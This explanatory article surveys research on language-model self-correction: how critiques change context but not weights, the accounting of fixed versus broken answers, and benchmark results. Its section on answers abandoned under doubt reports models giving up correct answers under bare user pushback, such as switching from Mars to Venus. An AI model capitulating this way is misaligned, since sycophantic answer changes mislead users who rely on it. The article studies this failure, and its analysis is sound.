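# Whether and How Language Models Can Improve from Their Own Critiques Within a Conversation

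## What changes, and what stays fixed, when a model criticises its own answer

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude can criticise its own answer when a user asks it to, and if the user then asks for a new answer, the new one is sometimes better. Researchers call this self-correction. The critique can change the next answer in that conversation, but it does not change the model. Anyone who asks the same question in a new conversation gets an answer from the same model, with no trace of the critique in it.

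The reason lies in how a model produces text, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

Apart from chance, the model's weights and its context determine the result. The weights are the numbers inside the network, billions of them in a large model, that determine how probable each possible next token is for a given text. Training sets them. The context is the text the model reads before it produces the next token. It consists of the conversation so far and any instructions or documents the operator has added. According to Anthropic's user tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*,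 all of Claude's information comes from one or the other. The context of the company's flagship models can hold up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

### One exchange, step by step

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A user asks for a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N (the question, x). The model answers with a loop that adds the numbers one at a time (y₀). It then receives its own answer with a request for feedback, and writes a critique (c) saying that the loop is slow and the formula N(N+1)/2 would be better. It then receives the question, answer and critique together, and writes a revision (y₁) that uses the formula.

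Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model writes y when its context is x. Leaving out the short instructions that ask for feedback and revision, the exchange goes like this:

- the model samples y₀ from p(y | x);
- it samples c from p(c | x, y₀);
- it samples y₁ from p(y | x, y₀, c).

The letter p stands for the same function in all three lines because the weights are the same. Only the text to the right of the bar has grown. Madaan and colleagues also use one symbol for the model at every step. When they repeat the loop, they append all the earlier answers and critiques to the prompt. They describe this as letting the model "learn from past mistakes", but the learning consists of having that text in the prompt.

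Developers who build on these models see this directly. OpenAI describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", so a program has to supply the first turn again to get a second. Even when OpenAI's servers store the conversation, OpenAI bills the earlier tokens as new input each time. Anthropic also requires the full history with every request, and it accepts earlier "assistant" messages that Claude never wrote. A developer could therefore write the critique by hand, present it as the model's own, and still get a revision, because the model revises y₁ in response to the critique's text, whoever wrote it.

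If a model can correct its answer, why does it not give the correct answer at once? Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, raise this puzzle, and the notation helps with it. Averaged over all the first answers and critiques that the model might have written, the probability of a given revision is

q(y₁ | x) = Σ p(y₀ | x) · p(c | x, y₀) · p(y₁ | x, y₀, c),

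where the sum runs over every y₀ and c. This q and the original p(y | x) come from the same weights and the same question, yet they are different distributions, and nothing in the formula makes q the better one.

A model's revised answer can be better than its first, because writing a critique lets the model do more computation on the problem and because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them is straightforward. The revised answer can also be worse. Huang and colleagues point out that feedback is in effect an additional prompt, which may lead the model away from a good first answer. Whether the answer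 improves or gets worse depends on the task and the model.

### What a training step needs

Running a model, called inference, uses its weights and the context to produce tokens without changing the weights. Training produces new weights, but it requires mechanisms that a conversation lacks.

A training step starts from a number that scores the model's output, either a loss, which should go down, or a reward, which should go up. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the score would change if that weight changed slightly. Last comes the update, which moves each weight a small distance in the direction that improves the score. For a loss L, with θ standing for all the weights and η for the step size, the rule in its simplest form is

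θ(new) = θ − η · ∇L(θ).

A toy model with a single weight w can show how training works. The model chooses between two tokens that could open the body of the summing function: "for", which starts the loop, and "return", which starts the formula. The probability of "return" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.5 at w = 0. A trainer who wants the formula can use −ln(p) as the loss, which is 0.69 at w = 0. The gradient there is −0.5, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves w from 0 to 0.5 and raises p to 0.62. The probability stays at 0.62 for every user and in every later conversation until someone trains the model again.

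When a user types "that is wrong" in an ordinary chat, a few tokens join the context, but no program turns them into a loss or updates the model's weights. Training uses separate commands. In Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, part of a service for training models remotely, one command computes the gradients, the next updates the weights, and a third exports the trained model for inference. An ordinary chat runs none of these. Praise doesn't change the weights either. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, telling a model that it did a good job "won't affect its weights at all". Developers deliberately keep the weights of released models fixed, for reasons that include cost and safety.

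### Why the improvement disappears, and what memory features keep

When the conversation ends, y₀ and c drop out of the context. The next person to ask for the summing function gets a sample from p(y | x) again. Because sampling is random, the model may write the formula this time, but the chance of that is the same as before the loop was criticised. MIT's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* similarly says that the knowledge a model picks up from examples in its context "disappears before the next conversation".

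Memory features let ChatGPT and Claude recall things from weeks ago by supplying them with text. Willison's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), written when OpenAI introduced the feature, quotes the hidden instructions that ChatGPT received at the start of each conversation. According to these instructions, the model could write notes to a tool called "bio", and the notes would appear in its context in future conversations. OpenAI has since handed much of the note-taking to a background process, described in its *Dreaming*, that goes through past chats and compiles information to give to new ones.

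Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes an even simpler arrangement. Claude asks to create or read a file, the developer's application carries out the request, and the contents come back as text in the conversation. Users can also inspect and correct what these systems remember, whereas nobody can find and delete a sentence in a network's weights. In *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic promises that users can browse Claude's memories by topic and change or remove whatever they like.

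Notes can still help a lot. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested them on 97 simulated customer-service tasks from a bank, with four attempts at each task. Their agents (models that use tools over many steps) could already search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote down a rule that it could look up later. With only this feedback, Mistral Large's success rate rose to 1.6 times its rate without memory. When the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times that baseline.

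The researchers then froze the notes and swapped them between models. Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points over its own baseline from notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained nearly 7 points from Mistral's. Since the gains carried over to a different model, they cannot be stored in the first model's weights. The size of the gains warrants some caution because the three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and the swapped notes came from runs in which the agent had seen verified solutions to the same tasks. The notes therefore probably contained some of the right answers.

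Conversations can affect a model's weights more slowly, through separate training. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left a particular setting on. That training happens later, using the gradient of a loss to update the weights, and does not change the model in the current conversation.

### The vocabulary of lasting change

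For the improvement to last without notes, p(y | x) itself has to change, so that the model produces the formula on its first try. Researchers in this area call the model a policy, meaning the probability distribution over answers that it gives for each prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and the update makes high-reward answers more probable. The reward can be as simple as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

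Training is on-policy if the answers come from the current version of the model, and off-policy if they come from somewhere else, such as a human expert or a stronger model. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that a model trained only to imitate someone else's good answers gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. It also explains that reinforcement learning can mark an answer as wrong without identifying the error. If a model answers "21" to an arithmetic problem, a reward of zero indicates that 21 is wrong, but not whether the model took the operations in the wrong order or made a calculation error.

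Distillation gives more detail. It trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another, the teacher, assigns to each next token. In the on-policy version the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token of it. Thinking Machines measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a single next token it is

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ s(token) · ln[ s(token) / t(token) ],

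where s and t are the student's and the teacher's probabilities and the sum runs over all possible tokens.

In the earlier two-token example, the student, which sees only the question, gives "for" and "return" a probability of 0.5 each. The teacher gives "for" 0.1 and "return" 0.9. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two models match. The order of the models matters, since swapping student and teacher in the formula would change the first figure from 0.51 to 0.37.

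In distillation, the teacher is usually a larger model than the student, but it can also be the same model with the critique in its context. The KL divergence between the two then measures how much the critique changes the model's next-token distribution, and distillation trains the weights to reproduce that change without the critique. Whether this improves the model depends on the critique, because a low divergence means only that the student's predictions match the teacher's, including any mistakes that came from the critique.

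### Where the information comes from

The only inputs to the formula for q are the question and the weights. Correction under this condition is unaided self-correction, which Huang and colleagues call intrinsic self-correction. It can bring out knowledge already in the weights, such as the formula for the sum, but it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

Revision with external feedback can look much like self-critique in the chat, but the context also contains information from outside the model, such as the error message from a failed test, a search result, a user's reply, or another model's critique. If someone runs the loop for a very large N and reports that it took an hour, the model has a measurement that it could not have produced by rereading its code.

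In experiments, the effect of a model's own critique can be hard to separate from the effect of outside information. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier work had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model wrote its own critiques, but the stopping rule kept it from changing answers that were already right, and the gains disappeared without that rule. They also found a case in which the request for feedback described the task more fully than the original question had, so the new information came from whoever wrote the prompt. Stav and colleagues have since reported gains without outside help, most consistently on tasks where the model can check its answer against explicit rules.

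"Does self-critique work?" combines three questions: whether the answer gets better, whether the model gets better, and where the information came from. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that writes a fix for a bug, runs the tests, reads the error messages, criticises its own work and tries again. Information from the tests may well improve the fix, but the model itself does not change. If the developers later train the model on the successful and failed attempts, the same error messages help to change its weights.

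An agent that reviewed its code without running any tests might also produce a better fix, with no new information and no change to the model. Developers could train a model only on its own unaided critiques. This would change the model, but without an external check on which critiques were right, the change could be for the worse.

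## When a model's critique of its own answer improves the answer

Huang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answered a school maths problem and was then told to review its answer for problems. In one, it first calculated that gift bags for a party would cost $18. Its review found that it had adjusted twice for guests who would not come, and it gave the correct answer, $24. In the other, it correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. After the same instruction, its review wrongly reported a mistake in the calculation, and its final answer was wrong.

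### What a second pass adds

A second pass gives the model more computation. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so a single-letter answer gets very little. A critique of three hundred tokens gets hundreds of times as much, and the model can read its intermediate results back from the context. Other kinds of text would have the same benefits. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared critique methods with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for step-by-step reasoning in the first answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, chain of thought raised average accuracy from 86.5% to 92.0%, and the critique method Self-Refine raised it to 91.7%, so critique was no better than reasoning step by step once. On MATH, a harder set, Self-Refine raised accuracy by 6.7 points, while chain of thought lowered it by 2.5.

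The critique also changes the context. In a dialogue from Madaan and colleagues, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the first reply contains no information about the game. A critique that points this out makes an informative reply more likely.

A model can also improve its answer by restating the task instead of critiquing the answer. In *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models restated the task as a list of variables and constraints before answering again. One of the tests was Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. Restating the task raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 39% to 88%, whereas a critique in the style of Self-Refine lowered it to 26%. Some of that gain may be due to the people who wrote the restating prompt, since it tells the model how to set up a problem.

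Revision is most likely to help when checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. One of the satisfiability problems that Stav and colleagues used has 19 variables, so there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways to assign true or false to them. Checking a proposed assignment requires only confirming that each of 40 short clauses contains at least one true term. A model that cannot search half a million assignments may still be able to do this, and a clause that fails the check shows which variables to reconsider.

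There is no such gap when a model recalls a fact. If its weights associate a composer with the wrong birth year, a critic with the same weights will probably find that year convincing too. The critic can also share the faults in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models (1.5 to 8 billion weights) their own failed reasoning and the correct answer, then asked them to write a hint for another attempt without revealing the answer. The hints raised accuracy by only 4.4 points on average, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Larger models may well do better, but a model that cannot explain its error when given the correct answer is unlikely to find the error without it.

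The first answer can also interfere with the critique, because the answer and its reasoning are still in the context. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Huang and Zhang placed worked derivations in a model's earlier turn on arithmetic problems and found that a derivation could keep the model from changing a wrong answer as well as a right one.

Asking a model to find problems also suggests that there are some. Huang and colleagues think this explains their results on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where the wrong options often look relevant and so give a model pressed to find fault a plausible answer to switch to. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, varied the request directly. Eleven models answered yes/no questions about passages from the BoolQ test, then revised the same first answers under five instructions that ranged from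 strongly favouring the old answer to strongly favouring a switch. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, and the more forceful requests to switch added more newly wrong answers than newly corrected ones.

### The accounting

Let a be the accuracy of the first answers. The fixing rate f is the share of wrong first answers that revision makes right, and the breaking rate b is the share of right ones that it makes wrong. The right answers after revision are those that were right and survived, a(1 − b), plus those that were wrong and got fixed, (1 − a)f:

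accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

Subtracting a leaves a change of (1 − a)f − ab. Revision therefore helps only if (1 − a)f exceeds ab, which is the same as requiring

b < f(1 − a)/a.

If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and can fix 30% of its errors, revision corrects 3 of the 10 wrong answers. To improve accuracy overall, it must break fewer than 3 of the 90 right ones, so the breaking rate b must stay below about 3.3%. If the questions were harder and the model got only half of them right, b could be anything below 30% with the same fixing rate.

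Zhang gives the same formula, and two cases in the study show how much starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-70B answered 89% of the BoolQ questions correctly and then fixed 35% of its errors. It changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, but this exceeded the break-even rate of 4.2%, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. On GSM8K, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B also fixed 35% of its errors, and it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because only 17% of its first answers had been right. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

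Each rate depends on two steps, a breakdown similar to the one in *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026). To fix a wrong answer, a model has to flag it and then find the right one, but it can break a right answer just by flagging it and changing it, since most questions have only one right answer. Suppose a critic flags 10% of all answers at random, and revision fixes half of the wrong answers it flags and ruins every right one. A model that starts at 90% accuracy gains half a percentage point and loses nine, ending at 81.5%. A critic that detects errors no better than chance therefore makes a good model less accurate, however skilled the model is at repair.

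Stronger models may also fix a smaller share of their errors, because their remaining errors are harder. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy on a set of maths problems, fixed 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7%. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors on 500 problems and corrected about five of them.

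A system can lower its breaking rate by revising only some answers. Zhang trained classifiers to decide whether to ask for a revision, based on the first answer and signs of the model's confidence in it. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ without revision, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% with the classifier. The classifier can also block useful revisions. On a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised another Qwen model's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the classifier the score stayed at 56.1%. Training a classifier requires questions with known answers. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records do not confirm in every case that the training and test questions were separate.

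### Early gains and what lay behind them

Self-Refine made the idea popular in 2023. Wan and colleagues put its average gain at 20% across tasks, with only modest improvements in mathematics.

Later that year, Huang and colleagues tested unaided revision on reasoning problems and found that it almost always lowered accuracy. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on GSM8K after one round of critique and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA after one round. Other wordings of the request lowered accuracy less in some cases and more in others, but none raised it. The smallest loss on GSM8K came from asking GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, which lowered its accuracy from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200.

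GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA instead rose to 89.7% when the correct labels were used to decide when to stop revising, as in the earlier studies with large gains. This stopping rule sets b to zero in the formula, so accuracy cannot fall, however poor the critiques are. Each question has five options, so a program that made two different random guesses among the four remaining options for each question GPT-3.5 got wrong would fix half of those answers and reach about 88%. The labels could therefore account for nearly all of the apparent self-correction.

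Huang and colleagues take their example of an incomplete first prompt from Self-Refine, in which Madaan and colleagues had a model write text containing 20 to 30 given concepts. Self-Refine reported that critique raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the concepts in the first prompt, the first answers included 82% of them, and revision lowered the share to 75%.

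The last objection in "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" is that a critique and a revision take extra calls to the model, which could instead be used to answer the question several times and take the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer, 82.5% with a vote among three and 88.2% with a vote among nine. A debate in which copies of the model criticised one another scored 83.0% with nine responses.

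*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no reliable evidence that a model prompted to criticise itself could improve its best first answers on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks with unusually favourable properties, such as answers that a model can break into parts and check one at a time. Revision worked when reliable external feedback was available, or after large-scale training for the purpose. They concluded that the bottleneck was producing the critique, which challenges a common assumption in this research that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. They also asked researchers to start from the model's best possible first answer, since otherwise revision gets credit for fixing a bad prompt.

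Tie and colleagues reported more favourable results in 2025 with CorrectBench, a benchmark that covers eleven methods and uses about a hundred questions from each of seven datasets. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. However, the starting accuracy was below the 25% expected from random guessing among GPQA's four options, so the first answers may have suffered from the kind of weak prompt that Kamoi and colleagues warned about. Results also depended heavily on the method. Reflexion, in which the model writes reflections on its failed attempts, lowered GSM8K accuracy by 18.8 points when it ran without external tools. Models trained to reason at length gained little from further revision, probably because they already check their work while answering.

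Tie and colleagues also measured fixing and breaking rates, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a method in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, it fixed 52% of wrong answers and broke 6.7% of right ones. By the formula, these rates help only if fewer than 89% of first answers are right. Sonnet's initial accuracy was 88%, so the predicted gain is close to zero. On GPQA the rates were worse, with 32% of wrong answers fixed and 8.1% of right ones broken, but the formula gives a gain of 19 points because Sonnet's initial accuracy was only 32%. These calculations are approximate, because the answers being revised seem to have come from several models.

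### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues chose tasks on which they thought unaided revision had a fair chance of working. They used 234 solvable satisfiability problems, along with about 500 short-answer and 400 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They also used three word games and 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), an expert-level test. The models were Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a larger Gemini model. The larger Gemini was Gemini 3 Pro Preview on some tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro on others, because the preview became unavailable partway through. All models ran at temperature 0, a setting that always selects the most probable token.

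On satisfiability problems, the model received a second prompt to act as a "strict, skeptical" verifier, check each clause, and confirm or correct the assignment. On BBEH and HLE, the model wrote a separate critique before writing a new answer. The BBEH critic was instructed not to assume the answer was right or wrong, and to report only errors it could specify. These instructions should limit the needless changes that simply asking for faults encourages.

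Stav and colleagues report fixed and broken answers as shares of all answers. Dividing the fixed share by the share of first answers that were wrong, and the broken share by the share that were right, gives the fixing and breaking rates in the formula. The last column below shows the breaking rate at which each model would have gained nothing.

| Model and test | First accuracy | Revised accuracy | Fixing rate | Breaking rate | Break-even |
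|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, satisfiability | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH short answer | 35.3% | 47.0% | 22% | 7% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% | 100% |

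The satisfiability results are the clearest success for unaided revision in this literature. All five models improved, and on average revision removed about two thirds of their errors. Mistral Large corrected 76 of its 153 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 81 right answers to wrong ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed no correct answers to wrong ones on satisfiability, but on multiple-choice BBEH it changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. It had started with far fewer right answers than wrong ones, so it broke 38% of its right answers, almost twice the share of wrong answers it fixed.

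On HLE, Haiku's accuracy rose by five questions out of 200, even though it changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones. Its revised answer was right 12% of the time after a wrong first answer and 23% of the time after a right one, so the revised answer's correctness depended only weakly on the first's. Haiku seems to have been answering the questions afresh more than finding and fixing mistakes. Its gain was not statistically significant, though DeepSeek and Flash Lite made significant gains on the same test.

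Across the five models combined, revision produced significant gains on every benchmark, including the word games. One exception was Haiku's performance in Codenames, a word game where one player gives a clue that should lead another to certain words. Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7% of cases, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

To test whether ease of checking explained the differences, Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate how easy answers to each of the 23 BBEH tasks are to check. The rank correlation between ease of checking and the average gain from revision was 0.65, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in order. The correlation between the amount of reasoning a task requires and the gain was 0.54. Revision raised scores by 10.1 points on counting objects and lowered them by 4.3 on recommending films, where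 there is little to check an answer against. The relation is loose, since the task rated easiest to check gained only 3.1 points, while logic puzzles with a below-average rating gained 16.2. The correlation for individual models ranged from 0.13 to 0.68, and averaging over models tends to make such relations look stronger.

Some of the BBEH gains may be ones that chain of thought would have produced in one pass. The first BBEH prompt called the model a "precise short-answer engine" and requested only the answer, whereas the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. Stav and colleagues checked that revision added no information about the task, but it did invite more reasoning. The HLE results don't have this problem, because the first HLE prompt also requested detailed reasoning.

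The largest gap in the design is that Stav and colleagues did not compare revision, which used two or three calls per question, with a vote among several independent answers using the same amount of computation. For satisfiability, a rough comparison is possible. If Mistral Large solved a formula 34.6% of the time on average, two independent attempts with a perfect checker could solve at most 1 − 0.654² = 57% of the formulas. Revision reached 65%, which suggests that it did repair some answers. But three attempts could reach 72%, and a clause-by-clause check may take as much computation as several short answers. The results also come from a single run at temperature 0, so their variation between runs is unknown.

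Self-critique does not always help when answers are easy to check, either. Checking a solution to Game of 24 takes only arithmetic, yet when Wan and colleagues applied a Self-Refine critique to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, its success rate fell from 85% to 52%. Their percentages correspond to 98 puzzles, of which revision corrected 5 of the 15 wrong answers and made 37 of the 83 right answers wrong.

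### When the scorer cannot read the answer

Another of Wan and colleagues' results raises a doubt about such figures. A checklist-based method lowered the score of OpenAI's o3-mini on Game of 24 from 87% to zero. The scoring program probably didn't accept the format of the revised answers, since the model is unlikely to have replaced every correct solution with a wrong one.

A scoring program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and if the text breaks off early or uses the wrong format, the program counts the answer as wrong. An unreadable first answer followed by a readable revision then looks like a correction, and a readable answer followed by an unreadable revision looks like harm. Chen and colleagues split each change in accuracy into the part from questions where both answers were readable and the part from questions where the answer became readable or unreadable. In the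 12 combinations of model and task where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the second part was generally larger. They also forced a readable final answer from the models' existing reasoning, which closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and the effect among readable answers.

Revision seemed to do harm with one set of prompts, which tended to cut off the revised answer, but seemed to help the same models on the same tasks once the prompts were repaired. Among readable answers, revision hardly changed the results of models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and often worsened those of models with 2 billion or fewer. A small check on two much larger models found apparent gains of up to 27.5 points, but no net change among readable answers.

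This may explain Llama-3.1-8B's large gain in Zhang's study. Its first answers scored 17% on GSM8K, but Tie and colleagues measured the same model at 82% on questions from that set. The second pass raised the score to 43%, probably in part by recovering answers that the first prompt or its scoring had lost. The same explanation is less likely to account for the satisfiability results of Stav and colleagues, at least for the stronger models, which already scored well on their first answers.

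### Answers abandoned under doubt

In ordinary use, the request for revision is often just "Are you sure?" The question contains no information about the problem, so any correction has to come from the model, as in unaided revision. Laban and colleagues tested this question in *Are You Sure?* (2023), known as the FlipFlop experiment, along with variants such as a claim that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong. They found that such challenges made models change their answers and lowered accuracy.

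The failure persists in newer models. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists "self-doubt" as a separate failure, in which a model gives up a correct answer after simple questioning. In a related example, a Claude 4.5 model correctly said that Mars is called the Red Planet because of the iron oxide on its surface, then switched to Venus when the user replied that most people disagreed. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, challenged four leading models' answers to 200 reasoning and maths questions. Some models gave up correct answers while others kept them, and accuracy on the first answer did not explain the difference.

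Challenging a model's answer without giving a reason usually lowers accuracy. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model faced several kinds of pushback, from bare doubt to appeals to authority. The models changed right answers to wrong ones 42% and 43% of the time, and wrong answers to right ones 12.5% and 14% of the time. At those rates, pushback raises accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the first answers are right. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a worse result for short factual answers, where empty challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones but neither challenges nor asking again corrected wrong ones. One would expect this when checking an answer means recalling the same fact again.

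Some of these changes would have happened without any pressure, because a model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. Huang and Zhang separated this variation from the effect of pressure in a study of eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's challenge, but otherwise identical, about 760,000 times in all. On questions about whether an action was morally wrong, they measured only how often a model changed its verdict, which depended on the form of the challenge. When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini's rate of change rose by 38 points, compared with 5 for a mild objection without an opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose by 13 points for the confident opinion and 22 for the mild objection. The effects were around 40 points larger on questions where a model's repeated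 answers differed than on those where they all agreed.

On arithmetic problems, where a change to an answer is either a correction or an error, one model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any calculations.

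## Whether models act on criticism that is correct

A model may fail to improve its answer because it missed the fault, or because it found the fault but failed to fix it. Experiments on unaided revision don't separate these causes, because the same model writes the critique and acts on it. To measure only how well a model fixes faults, researchers have to supply criticism they know is correct.

### Exact feedback

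In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with writing tasks that a program can check. They used three types of task, with 480 cases of each. Length tasks required the text to have an exact number of words and to keep certain words or phrases. Lexical tasks required particular words, sometimes at a given position or at the end of a sentence. Compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence.

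The model wrote a draft, and the program reported every requirement that the draft violated. On a length task, for example, the report gave the current word count, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. The model could revise up to eight times, with its earlier drafts and their reports in the context. The same program decided whether a draft succeeded, so the criticism was always correct and complete.

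The loop stopped at the first successful draft, so the breaking rate was zero. Unlike the rule in some early self-correction studies, this stopping rule does not require the correct answers, so anyone could use it in practice.

Averaged over the three types of task, final success ranged from 17.4% to 99.8% across 19 models. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Length, first draft | Length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Mean of final scores |
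|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Nearly all of the best models' success on length tasks comes from revision, and their success rates are too high to be explained by luck. If GPT-5.6 Sol had ignored the reports and written nine independent drafts, each with a 5.2% chance of success, it would have solved at most 38% of the cases. The same calculation for Qwen3 1.7B gives about 2%, slightly more than it achieved, so the reports apparently didn't help it on these tasks.

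Size is a poor predictor of the results in between. Llama 3.1 8B has a quarter as many weights as Qwen3 32B but beat it by 20 points on average, mostly because of the length tasks. Better first drafts cannot account for Llama's advantage, because it also led when Jiang and colleagues had it and three other models of roughly similar size revise identical drafts on 240 length tasks. Starting from drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama succeeded on 85.4% of tasks and GLM on 8.3%. Starting from Llama's drafts, Llama succeeded on 76.2% and GLM on 12.9%. Llama led by at least 42 points in all six comparisons.

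The chat format may account for some of this, since each model used the format its developer had designed. In a separate comparison, Llama's success on length tasks fell from 79.0% to 47.7% when the conversation used a plain-text format instead.

### A draft that is twenty words too long

Suppose a draft has 120 words, the target is 100, and the model receives a report with the instruction to delete 20 words. A model that under-corrects might cut 8, leaving 112, and the next report would then contain an instruction to delete 12. If the model removed 40% of the excess each time, the draft would be within one word of the target after six revisions, but only exactly 100 words counts as success.

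Another model might reword a sentence but leave the count at 120, and it would then get the same request again. A model that over-corrects might cut 30 words, which leaves the draft 10 words short of the target but closer than before. Cutting 45 words would leave 75, which is further from the target than the original draft. A cut brings this draft closer only if it removes between 1 and 39 words.

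Jiang and colleagues measured these habits by giving ten models the same texts with requests to add or delete between 1 and 50 words. Qwen3 8B left the word count unchanged in half of its revisions, compared with 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time but often went too far, and 21% of its revisions left the text further from the target than before, compared with 14% for Qwen3 8B. Even so, Llama succeeded on 79% of the length tasks in the main experiment, and Qwen3 8B succeeded on 10%. Overshooting may be less harmful than leaving the length unchanged, because it at least produces a new draft and a new report to work from.

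These tendencies could also differ between adding and deleting. Qwen3 32B sometimes deleted too many words and added too few. Training also affects these tendencies. Llama's base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions, changed the length in the right direction only 31% of the time.

### Why failed attempts repeat earlier drafts

An exact copy of an earlier draft appeared in 85% of failed attempts on length tasks, 79% on lexical tasks and 90% on compositional tasks. The most common ending was three identical drafts in a row.

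When a model repeats a draft, it gets the same report as before, so its context gains only a second copy of text it already contained. Twelve of the 19 models also ran at temperature 0, which left no randomness to break the repetition. In 209 attempts, the first revision reproduced the first draft. When the researchers deleted the earlier dialogue in these attempts, they recreated the context that had led to the repetition, and the model wrote the same draft again in 199 of them.

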